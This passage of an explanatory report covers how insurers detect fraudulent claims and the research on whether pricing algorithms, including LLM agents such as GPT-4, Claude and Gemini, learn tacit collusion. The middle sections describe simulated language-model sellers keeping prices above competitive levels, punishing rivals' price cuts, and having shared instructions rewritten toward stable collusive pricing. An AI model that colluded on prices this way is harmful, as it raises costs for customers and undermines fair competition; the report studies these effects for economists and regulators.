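Insurers have responded with more software. Zurich (2025) announced a system for its UK business that connects records from many sources to alert claims handlers to suspicious activity. Aviva combines AI tools with human oversight. Aviva and Allianz UK publish their totals without the two figures that matter most in the inspection game, the share of false claims and the share of honest claims that their tools flag.

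Detection may not be keeping up. Australian insurers say their defences have fallen behind, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026). Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025), in *Accidents that never happened*, a report from the consultancy Milliman, write that even highly trained experts struggle to identify manipulated images. In a survey by Verisk (2026), one of the data brokers in the GM case, 58% of insurers were very confident that they could spot edited photos or videos, but only 32% were as confident about deepfakes. Verisk has a commercial interest in the subject, and confidence is a poor measure of accuracy when insurers never find out which fake claims they paid.

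### Honest claimants

In the inspection game with a working detector, nine out of ten flagged claims are honest, because that is the share at which an audit just pays for itself. At the European insurer, the best threshold would send about 19,500 honest claims a year to investigators. Dionne and colleagues count the €280 that each audit costs the insurer, but not what the delay costs the claimant. If the delay cost each honest claimant €500, the total would be €9.7 million, nearly half of the estimated saving.

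Honest people also use the software that makes fakes. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) reports a Verisk survey in which 52% of consumers thought it acceptable to adjust a claim photo's brightness or contrast, and 13% thought it acceptable to create a photo of damage that never happened. More than half of insurers believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter claim photos or documents don't realise it may count as fraud. More people are also turning to generative AI for help with their claims, and the trade journalist Emma Ann Hughes makes a similar point about text in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (2026).

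Software can detect that a photograph was brightened, but not whether the person who brightened it meant to deceive anyone. Suppose honest use of AI raises the share of honest claims that the detector flags from 10% to 30%, while it still flags 80% of false ones. If the insurer goes on auditing half of the flagged claims, the number of honest claimants it audits rises from 45 to 135 in every 900. At any given rate of fraud, an audit of a flagged claim is also less likely to find fraud, so the insurer will tolerate more of it, and the share of false claims rises from 1.4% to 4%.

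A wrong finding of fraud harms an honest claimant more than a delay does. Aviva rejects an entire claim if it finds that part of it is fraudulent, so a customer with a real flood and a retouched photograph could lose the whole payment. If audits wrongly found fraud in one honest claim in 20, and those claimants lost £3,000 on top of the payment, a 40% chance of an audit would add £60 to the expected cost of every honest claim. Some people with small losses would then do better not to claim, as Institut Louis Bachelier's *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?* notes in its account of research on audit errors.

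The same research found that the possibility of unjust punishment makes the insurer's threat to audit credible. A likely reason is that wrongful rejections save the insurer money. In the inspection game, an audit that wrongly rejected one honest claim in ten would save £200 on average, which is what the audit costs, so the insurer would have a reason to keep auditing even if nobody cheated. That would solve the commitment problem, but some honest customers would lose money they were owed. An insurer that judged its detector by the money it saved would count those wrongful rejections as successes.

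## How pricing algorithms learn to punish price cuts

The earlier example assumed that insurers A and B each expected a cut to £480 to start a price war, so both stayed at £500. Economists have tested whether pricing algorithms can learn this expectation by trial and error, without being told to cooperate or being able to communicate. The tests in this section all use simulated markets for ordinary products, where every customer costs the seller the same, so there is no adverse selection.

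### How Q-learning values a price cut

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table. Each row is a state, which in these experiments means the prices that all sellers charged in the last period. Each column is a price the algorithm could charge now. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, with later profits discounted, from charging price *a* in state *s* and the best-looking prices after that. At the end of each period, the algorithm updates the one entry it has just used:

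new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in state s′]

π is the profit the algorithm has just earned, s′ is the new state, and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets.

Take the yearly profits from the earlier example, and suppose A and B both charged £500 last year. A's table values another year at £500 at £1,000,000, which is what £50,000 a year forever is worth with a discount factor of 0.95. It gives the same value to £480, a price A has hardly tried. A now tries £480 at random while B stays at £500, so A earns £72,000. The new state is "A charged £480, B charged £500". If B has usually responded to cuts by moving to £480 and staying there, A's highest estimate for that state will be about £800,000, the value of £40,000 a year forever. With a learning rate of 0.15, the new estimate for the price cut is

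0.85 × £1,000,000 + 0.15 × (£72,000 + 0.95 × £800,000) = £974,800

A has just had its most profitable year, but its estimate for cutting the price has fallen below its estimate for staying at £500. The next time both insurers have charged £500, A will charge £500 again. If B had never responded to cuts, A could expect £72,000 every year, worth £1,440,000. The same update would then raise A's estimate for cutting to £1,066,000, and A would keep cutting.

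B's response comes from the same rule. When A charges £480, B earns £10,000 by staying at £500 and £40,000 by matching the cut, so its table comes to favour £480 in that state. Each table records only which profits followed which prices and contains nothing that represents a threat or an agreement.

The algorithm can learn what a price is worth only by charging it, so some of its prices have to be random. In the usual design, random prices are very common at first and become rarer over time. The chance of a random price in period *t* is e^(−βt), where β sets how quickly the chance falls. If β is 0.000004, the chance is 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

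### The founding experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such algorithms into a simulated market. Each sells its own version of a product that costs 1 to supply. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from the first is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. In this market, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The algorithms choose at the same moment from 15 possible prices, which run from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. That makes 225 states and 3,375 table entries. The algorithms receive both sellers' past prices and their own profits, but not the demand formula.

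To compare results, Calvano and colleagues used a profit measure that later studies have adopted:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The measure is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. If A and B earned £48,500 a year each, it would be 0.85.

The experiment tested 100 learning rates and 100 rates at which random trials became less frequent, with 1,000 runs for each combination. A run ended when neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods. That took between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending mainly on how long the random trials lasted. One of the main objections to the experiment is that this learning is too slow. If prices changed once an hour, a million periods would last 114 years.

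The profit measure averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 across the combinations. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly price. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the original program in another language and found the same range.

Most of the detailed results come from a single combination, a learning rate of 0.15 and a β of 0.000004, for which the measure averaged 0.85. With these settings, the two algorithms settled on the same constant price in 28% of runs and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, they repeated a cycle of prices, usually two periods long.

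### Forcing a price cut

High prices could mean that the algorithms had simply failed to discover that a lower price pays better. To check, Calvano and colleagues used a forced-deviation test:

1. Let both algorithms finish learning.
2. Override one of them for a single period, and set the price that earns it the most against the rival's current price.
3. Hand control back, and record what both algorithms charge from then on.

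After one algorithm cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. Prices then rose gradually, and in most cases they returned to their old level after five to seven periods.

The cut loses more profit in the next period than it gains in the first. Under the demand formula, each seller earns 0.323 per period at a price of 1.78. The most profitable one-period cut, to about 1.60, raises the profit of the seller that makes it to 0.355, a gain of about 0.03. If both sellers then charge 1.54, each earns only 0.250, about 0.07 less than before the cut. Over the whole sequence, the seller that cut its price lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

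Punishment was clearest after small cuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price by a few percent, both algorithms went below that price in the next period. A system that merely drifted back to its usual prices would not do this. The algorithm that had made the cut lowered its price again even though its rival's last price was still high, so its table must already have reflected the rival's likely response.

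In theory, sellers could also sustain high prices by threatening to punish a cut forever, as B does in the worked example. The algorithms never learned such a rule. Calvano and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because one algorithm would sooner or later have cut its price in a random trial and trapped both in a price war.

They also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Algorithms with no record of past prices earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the algorithms put little weight on the future, with a discount factor of 0.35, the profit measure fell to 0.16. The measure could reach about 0.12 without any cooperation, because the list of 15 prices did not include the exact competitive price. These results are strong evidence that punishment kept prices high in the main experiment, at least for this algorithm and this market.

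A pricing algorithm learns a strategy specific to the algorithm it trains with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit measure dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level. Training an algorithm in a simulator before using it would therefore shorten the learning that follows but not remove the need for it.

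### More sellers and less stable markets

Adding sellers makes a price cut more tempting. In this market, the best one-period cut from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit by about 22% with one rival and about 77% with three. Calvano and colleagues found that profits fell with more sellers, as the theory predicts, but stayed well above the competitive level. The table shows this and their other variations, each made separately.

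| Market | Profit measure |
| --- | --- |
| Two sellers with equal costs | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 0.71 |
| Two sellers, with large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| Two sellers with identical products | Above 0.77 |
| Two sellers choosing from 100 prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

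Part of the drop with more sellers comes from the learning method. The table has about 50,000 entries with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four, while the number of random trials stays the same. With more trials, the figure for three sellers rose to almost 0.75. Entry and exit weakened the punishments most, making price cuts profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

All these sellers set their prices at the same time. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) studies two Q-learning algorithms that take turns setting prices, which is closer to how insurers reprice on their own schedules. Each price stays fixed while the rival responds, so a seller that cuts its price faces the rival's response before it can change its price again. Each algorithm also needs less information, because its price depends only on the rival's current price.

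When the algorithms had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a high price and punished cuts. As the number of possible prices grew, they more often fell into cycles, in which sellers lower their prices in small steps until one raises its price sharply and the decline begins again. Petrol prices in some cities follow the same pattern. Klein found that the cycles generally weren't an equilibrium, so at least one seller could have done better with a different rule. Average prices were still above the competitive level.

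### A faster learner

Q-learning is slow partly because each update changes only one table entry and leaves the estimates for neighbouring prices unchanged. Frick (2026) gives a second reason in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. A rival that charges random prices doesn't respond to price cuts, so an algorithm cannot learn that a cut brings punishment until most of the random trials are over.

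Frick put a more modern method, known as soft actor-critic, into the same two-seller market. It uses two neural networks. The critic estimates the long-run profit of any price, given last period's prices, and the actor sets the price and moves towards those the critic rates highly. Three features speed up learning:

- Each observation changes the estimates for similar prices as well as for the price the seller charged.
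- Prices can take any value within a range, so there is no list to work through.
- The amount of randomness depends on the situation, and the algorithm can experiment less where one price is clearly best.

The algorithm also maximises average profit without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour, profits a year away would be worth practically nothing.

Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, equivalent to almost six years of hourly prices. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed. At the end, the profit measure ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.30. This mean is well below the 0.85 for Q-learning and below the roughly 0.40 that two sellers would earn by setting prices at random. About one run in ten ended above 0.50.

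Frick then applied the forced-deviation test to each seller in turn, making 200 forced cuts across the 100 runs. Of these cuts, 36% were unprofitable. The paper's abstract describes this as 36% of simulations, but it is a share of forced cuts. High prices can sustain themselves only if a cut is unprofitable for both sellers in the same run. At most 36 runs can have met that condition, and the number may well be lower.

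The share doesn't show how high prices were, either. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of forced cuts were unprofitable. At the competitive price, no seller gains from a one-time change, so a cut is unprofitable even if rivals don't punish it. The 36% therefore needs to be read alongside the prices. Runs in which cuts were unprofitable tended to have higher profits, but the correlation was only 0.20.

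The other 64% of cuts raised profit, but only slightly. Across all 200 cuts, the median gain was 0.003% and the mean 0.06%. These figures are small partly because Frick averages over the 100 periods from the cut onwards, so a cut that raised one period's profit by 10% and met no response would count as a 0.1% gain.

In the runs where the cut was unprofitable, the response resembled the one Calvano and colleagues had found. The rival lowered its price for one period, and then the two sellers raised their prices in small steps, each matching the other. In one run that Frick examined closely, prices recovered after small cuts, but a large cut made both sellers settle at a second resting point near the competitive price. Of the unprofitable cuts, 83% were still unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods.

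Frick's results also depend on the number of sellers. With three sellers, the mean profit measure was about 0.25 and the share of runs with effective punishment fell to 30%. With four, profits were lower still and punishment took about 100,000 periods to develop. The faster method cuts learning time by a factor of about 20, but it makes collusion less reliable and less profitable.

### Language models that need no training period

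A seller can also let a language model set its prices. The model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so it can start without a training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested this in the two-seller market from the Q-learning experiments. Each seller used its own copy of OpenAI's GPT-4. Every period, the model received the seller's cost, a suggested price ceiling, its own notes from the previous period, and up to 100 periods of data on both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the rival was also a machine.

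Fish and colleagues tested two wordings of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. With both wordings, prices and profits over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level. With one, profits were close to the monopoly level and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of periods to reach a similar outcome. An updated version of the paper reports that the results also hold with the later model GPT-5.2, with small random changes in the market, and with sellers that use different algorithms.

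To find out why the models kept prices high, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of completed runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the model's price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by a similar amount. These changes are evidence that the notes affect the price and are not just an explanation written afterward. But the effect is small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the notes mentioned a price war.

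The evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker. If one seller lowered its price by 10 cents, the other's price in the next period was on average 1 cent lower with the first wording and 0.2 cents lower with the second. The Q-learning algorithms responded to the most tempting cut by lowering their prices by more than the cut. These results aren't directly comparable, because Fish and colleagues measured responses to ordinary price changes, not forced cuts. Still, an average response this small would hardly deter a rival, so the models' caution about price wars probably did more than punishment to keep prices high.

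### How the instructions change the price

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differ in only a few lines. The first repeats that the model should not undermine profitability. The second invites it to try risky or aggressive options and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." The first prompt led to much higher prices. Models given that prompt still answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the difference did not come from missing information. The second prompt seems to have worked by directing the models' attention to undercutting, which came up much more often in their notes.

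A company could also let software write the instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 compete in four simulated markets for 30 periods each. Another model then read the records and rewrote the instructions that both sellers shared. This process ran three times. The rewriting model could give general advice but not specific prices.

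By the third round, the instructions told each seller to avoid matching its rival's price, keep a steady discount relative to the rival, and return quickly to a price that had worked. An earlier version advised following the rival's price upwards. Prices became steadier and the two sellers' profits moved closer to their monopoly levels, but their combined profit did not change significantly. The word "stable" in the title is therefore accurate, but the study doesn't show that rewriting the instructions makes collusion more profitable. Prices were already above the competitive level before the first rewrite. Sharing one set of instructions also makes it easier for sellers to coordinate, and independent rivals would not normally share instructions.

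In *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) ran a two-seller market with instructions in English and in Portuguese. Prices settled above the competitive level, but the outcomes differed between the two languages.

How a seller connects the model to the market has a larger effect. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Most of the seven ordinary learning algorithms tested ended up charging close to cost. But two language models kept prices high when each set one price every period and received the full record of past prices, including the rival's. In a set-up that cost less to run, each model received only a summary and chose, every 25 periods, how often to charge each possible price. Two models working this way moved towards the competitive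 price.

When Bichler and colleagues had models with different set-ups compete, one sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge just below it. The high-priced seller then occasionally cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. So prices can stay above cost for a long time without settling at a stable level.

### Markets that mix different models

Competing sellers will often buy their software from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in the same kind of market and gave them small, cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. The instructions shortened the wording that had produced the higher prices in Fish and colleagues' study. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and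 the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Models used by the four sellers | Profit measure | Average price | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
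| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Results differed greatly between models, even though the market and the instructions were the same. A low profit measure didn't always mean low prices. The GPT sellers earned less than the competitive profit because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs got stuck at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

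Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit measure was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Markets with one seller of each model were the exception, with half of those runs ending near the competitive price. DeepSeek sellers earned much higher profits when paired with Gemini than among themselves. Lee's explanation is that Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and that prices stopped falling after about 30 periods and mostly stayed where they were. The data fit this explanation, but none of the individual differences between mixed and single-model markets remained significant on the main test after Lee corrected for making seven comparisons.

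In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. Its average price was 1.79 and its profit measure was 0.87, compared with 1.85 and 0.59 for Gemini. The price gap lasted because Gemini rarely responded to being undercut. After period 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%. In the first 30 periods, both had done so about half the time.

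A rival could therefore have undercut these models late in a run with little risk of a price war. Early retaliation may have taught the models not to try, but inertia could also explain their behavior, and Lee did not force any price cuts to test which explanation is right. The study also covers only the cheapest models, one set of instructions and markets with four sellers, so it can't show how language models' prices change as sellers join a market, or whether stronger models would notice that their rivals had stopped responding.

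## High prices without punishment, and the dispute over simulations

Prices can also stay high without punishment because the algorithms never learn that a price cut would be profitable. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, follow Calvano and co-authors in calling collusion "genuine" when punishment keeps prices high and "spurious" when the algorithms miss the profitable cut. Many studies of spurious collusion use algorithms that keep no record of past prices. These algorithms can't punish a cut, so any high prices they set must have another cause.

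### Estimates that lock in early

Suppose insurers A and B use Q-learning without any record of past prices. Each has one estimate for £500 and one for £480, and all the estimates start at zero. If both happen to charge £500 first, each earns £50,000. The estimate for £500 rises and the one for £480 stays at zero. After many years at £500, A values that price at £1,000,000. A random trial of £480 then earns £72,000, but with a learning rate of 0.15 it raises the estimate for £480 only to

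0.15 × (£72,000 + 0.95 × £1,000,000) = £153,300

Even if B stays at £500, A needs 24 such trials before £480 looks better. If A charges a random price 2% of the time, and half of those prices are £480, that takes about 2,400 periods. If the random trials stop sooner, A stays at £500.

Chica and colleagues prove that algorithms that remember last period's prices can settle on high prices without punishment. The algorithms experiment by choosing prices at random, favouring those with higher estimated value. If the estimates start at zero, there is a positive chance that every seller charges the same high price from the start and never tries a lower one. The proof follows a single sequence of events, so it gives only a minimum for this chance. Sellers can also get stuck at the competitive price in this way. In 1974, Michael Rothschild described a similar problem for a single seller, which may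 settle on the wrong price even if it experiments optimally, because it learns about demand only at the prices it charges.

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) is a theoretical study of Q-learning without a record of past prices, in markets where the cheapest seller wins every customer. If the algorithms never experiment, any price that both sellers charge can last forever, but if they keep experimenting at a small, constant rate, only the competitive price lasts in the long run.

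The return to the competitive price can be extremely slow, however, and the delay grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. Experiments with very low prices cause much of this delay. If A tries £410 while B charges £500, A earns only £9,000 that year, but Q-learning adds the £950,000 that A expects from later years, so £410 looks almost as good as £500. Inflated estimates like this interrupt the rounds of undercutting that would bring prices down, and both sellers raise their prices again. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one seller from experimenting with unprofitable prices, the market reached the competitive price in a manageable time.

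### Estimates that move together

Two algorithms can make matching errors even though each experiments independently. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling. With A and B both at £500 and experimenting rarely, it works like this:

1. A tries £480, finds that it earns £72,000, and switches.
2. B's profit falls to £10,000, and B soon switches to £480 too.
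3. Both now earn £40,000, so both estimates for £480 fall.
4. The estimates for £500 change little, because neither seller is charging it, and they still mostly reflect the time when both did. Both sellers go back to £500 at about the same time, and the cycle starts again.

Each algorithm compares what it earns at £500 when its rival charges £500 with what it earns at £480 when its rival charges £480. For any given rival price, £480 always earns more than £500, but the algorithm can rarely make that comparison.

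Banchio and Mantegazza calculated when coupling occurs in a simple game. Two players have $2 each and decide whether to put it into a pool, which multiplies the money by *g*, a number between 1 and 2, and splits it equally. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both contribute. This structure is called a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the choice between £500 and £480 has it too. In a smoothed version of the learning process, players who start with identical estimates are certain to end up keeping their money if the share of random choices is at least

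1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The threshold rate of experimentation is 18% when *g* is 1.2 and 67% when *g* is 1.8. Below the threshold, the result depends on the starting estimates, and the players may contribute more than half the time. No real seller would set two-thirds of its prices at random, so experimentation is not a practical way to prevent high prices when both sides gain a lot from them.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) found a similar link between simpler algorithms called bandits, which track the average profit from each action and use no information about rivals. Two identical bandits with no randomness make the same choice every period. Each would earn £50,000 at £500 and £40,000 at £480, and neither would ever earn the £72,000 that comes from undercutting the other. Douglas and colleagues prove that pairs of bandits without randomness always end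 up at the high price. Pairs that keep making random choices at a constant rate never do in the long run, and pairs whose random choices die out sometimes do. Constant random choices cost money, so a firm that wants the most profitable bandit has a reason to pick one that can end up at high prices.

### Updating every price at once

Coupling depends on the estimate for £500 going out of date while both sellers charge £480. Banchio and Mantegazza show that coupling disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed. When both sellers charge £480, A would then also record that £500 would have earned only £10,000, so it would have no reason to raise its price again.

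According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced high prices in simulations to algorithms updating one price at a time. Xu and Zhao prove that in the markets they model, algorithms that update every price reach the competitive price even without experiments. To update every price, however, A has to know how many customers it would have won at prices it did not charge. It can work this out if it sees B's price and understands how customers choose, but not from its own sales alone.

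### Estimators that leave rivals out

Instead of tracking a value for each price, a seller can estimate a demand formula and charge the price that earns the most under it. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, compare "informed" sellers, whose formula includes rivals' prices, with "oblivious" sellers, whose formula includes only their own. In one of their examples, each seller's average sales are

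2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

and the product costs nothing to supply. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. Suppose the two prices have always moved together. When both rise by 0.1, each seller loses 0.06 of its sales, not 0.1. An oblivious seller concludes that customers care less about its price than they really do, and charges 2.08. If the two prices had moved independently, it would have measured its customers' response correctly, and two such sellers would end up at 1.56.

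The sellers in this model learn about demand by adding a small random amount to each price, which also makes their prices move independently. If the random amounts shrink at the rate that suits a monopolist, two oblivious sellers can settle anywhere from near the competitive price to near the monopoly price, depending on chance. If the amounts don't shrink, prices reach the competitive level, but the sellers keep losing revenue because of them. Informed sellers reach the competitive price without this permanent loss, and they earn more than oblivious sellers in the same market.

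Prices can also rise above the competitive level when that level is the only stable one. In *Collusive Outcomes without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) give each seller two models of its rival, one in which the rival's price is fixed and one in which it follows the seller's own price. Random shocks usually move the two prices independently, but occasionally they move both in the same direction. Each seller then starts to believe that the other follows and raises its price, which seems to confirm the belief. Prices climb to near the monopoly level and later fall as the sellers undercut each other, which to an outsider would look like a cartel followed by a price war. These episodes don't arise if both sellers treat the rival's price as fixed, and they disappear as the number of sellers grows.

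### The case against the Q-learning results

Some economists think the best-known experiments, in which Q-learning seemed to learn punishment, also show a failure to learn. The most detailed criticism is *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022). *Management Science* published a later version in 2026.

One problem is that the algorithms take hundreds of thousands of periods to start colluding. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and co-authors used, the first 100 periods account for 99.4% of the value of all future profit, and in those periods the algorithms choose nearly every price at random. Collusion that starts so late is worth practically nothing to a firm with this objective. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* therefore concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm. The discount factor is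 part of the problem, since a firm that reprices every hour cares about far more than its next 100 prices. But raising the factor towards 1 makes the entries in the Q-learning table very large, which causes numerical problems.

The experiments also require both sellers to start the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and list of prices, and to keep using it. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that this much coordination would suggest an explicit cartel agreement. They also found that the first alternative pricing rule they tried earned more than Q-learning, so a firm acting alone would have reason to switch. Their objection is strong, because Calvano and co-authors found that trained Q-learning algorithms lost most of their extra profit when paired with algorithms they had not trained with.

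Their doubts about punishment are harder to settle. In a version of the market with only two prices, the algorithms did not systematically learn collusive strategies, and a substantial share of the high prices were not supported by a collusive equilibrium. They also show that prices can fall and recover after a forced cut even when the strategies are not collusive. Other researchers have found that the algorithms react to price rises as they do to price cuts, which would be odd if the reaction were a punishment. However, besides the pattern of prices, the original experiments showed that forced cuts nearly always lost money and that high profits depended on a record of past prices.

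Frick's faster algorithms, which do not discount future profits, partly answer the objection about time. But they punished price cuts less reliably, and both sellers still ran the same algorithm and started it at the same time. Den Boer and co-authors accept that someone could build a pricing algorithm that performs well and learns to collude. They advise competition agencies to worry for now about software that carries out a cartel agreement or that programmers write with collusion in mind.

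### Sellers who reprice at different times

Nearly all of these experiments have sellers change their prices at the same moment or take strict turns. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two Q-learning sellers reprice at random times and varied how often those times coincided. They tested three versions of the algorithm:

- With no information about the rival's price, high prices almost disappeared when the sellers repriced independently.
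- With the rival's average price since the seller's own last change, profits were barely higher than with untrained algorithms, and the researchers found hardly any punishment.
- With the rival's current price, profits stayed high and punishment was common, even when the sellers never repriced together.

Coupling needs both sellers to return to the high price together, so it breaks down when they reprice at different times. If A goes back to £500 while B is still at £480, A earns £10,000 and learns to avoid £500. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this by letting two algorithms reprice together 100,000 times and then making them reprice at different times. The algorithms had been alternating between high and low prices, but after the change they charged the low price most of the time.

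So independent timing reduces spurious collusion but does not stop sellers who can see each other's current prices from punishing one another. UK insurers, which receive market prices weeks late and as averages, are closest to the second version. The tests with price information used only ten runs for each setting, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Petrol markets provide some real-world evidence that simultaneous price changes can raise prices. Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001, and most academic studies of the scheme report higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices more visible to customers without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition increased. The two markets differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

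### Tables and neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran pairs of identical algorithms 20 times in the two-seller market from the Q-learning experiments. The profit measure was about 0.6 for Q-learning with a table, about 0.1 for deep Q-networks, which estimate the same values as the table, and close to 0 for proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the pricing strategy directly. Pairs that mixed the two neural methods were less likely to charge high prices.

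Neural networks also soon earned more than trained table-based algorithms when Deng and colleagues had the two compete directly. Among table-based algorithms, a seller with a much higher learning rate charged less than its rival and made more profit. A firm can therefore gain by improving its algorithm when its rival does not, which supports den Boer and co-authors' point about commitment.

Neural networks do not always compete. Frick's method, which also uses deep reinforcement learning, averaged 0.30, and an earlier study by Matthias Hettich found that deep Q-learning produced results similar to those of Calvano and co-authors. Deng and colleagues used the same untuned standard network for every neural method, so some of the difference between studies may come from the settings.

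### Algorithms and human sellers

People also collude tacitly, so algorithms make matters worse only if they keep prices higher than people would. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares algorithms and people in the same laboratory market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller and will pay up to 4. Sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5 and have no costs. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. The human participants played three games, of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new opponents each time.

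| Average market price | People, first game | People, third game | Trained Q-learning algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sellers | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three sellers | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the algorithms kept prices well above those charged by even experienced people, but with three, their prices were higher only than those of beginners. Punishment explains most of the algorithms' success, because a price cut was unprofitable in 81% of the two-seller runs and 63% of the three-seller runs. The best algorithms charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 in the last round, dropped to 1 if anyone had cut the price, and went back to 4 once everyone had charged 1.

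Werner chose the settings that worked best in millions of simulations, which favours the algorithms. Across all settings, 53% of the strategies that algorithms learned in three-seller markets were to charge the competitive price. The settings chosen for two sellers also required very long training. After 100 million periods, the algorithms would still have picked more than a third of their prices at random, while the people had 53 rounds in total.

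In markets that mixed people and algorithms, the algorithms had finished learning and kept their strategies fixed. One person and one algorithm reached an average price of 2.61, not significantly different from the 2.48 that two people reached. In markets with three sellers, replacing one of three people with an algorithm seems to have lowered the average price from 1.86 to 1.32, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). With one person and two algorithms, the average was 2.48. So the first firm in a three-seller market to adopt such an algorithm may make the market more competitive, and the second may reverse the effect.

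### Rules that people write

Many sellers use simpler software that follows fixed rules, such as matching the lowest rival price. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants designed such rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial tools. Pairs of rules then competed for 50 periods, taking turns to set a price from 2 to 10. The seller with the lower price won each sale.

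Prices rose in most treatments where the dashboard offered help, such as a warning about price wars. They were highest when it offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, which copies the rival's last price. Advice from a language model did not raise prices further. Most of the increase came from higher opening prices and more forgiving rules.

In separate simulations, language models designed the rules themselves. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often chose tit-for-tat and set prices well above those of the human participants. Other models more often chose to undercut and kept prices low.

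Rules like these avoid the objection about time because they respond to price cuts from the first day. They also need no hidden agreement between firms, since a software company can offer the same ready-made rule to all of them.

### Why the cause of a high price matters

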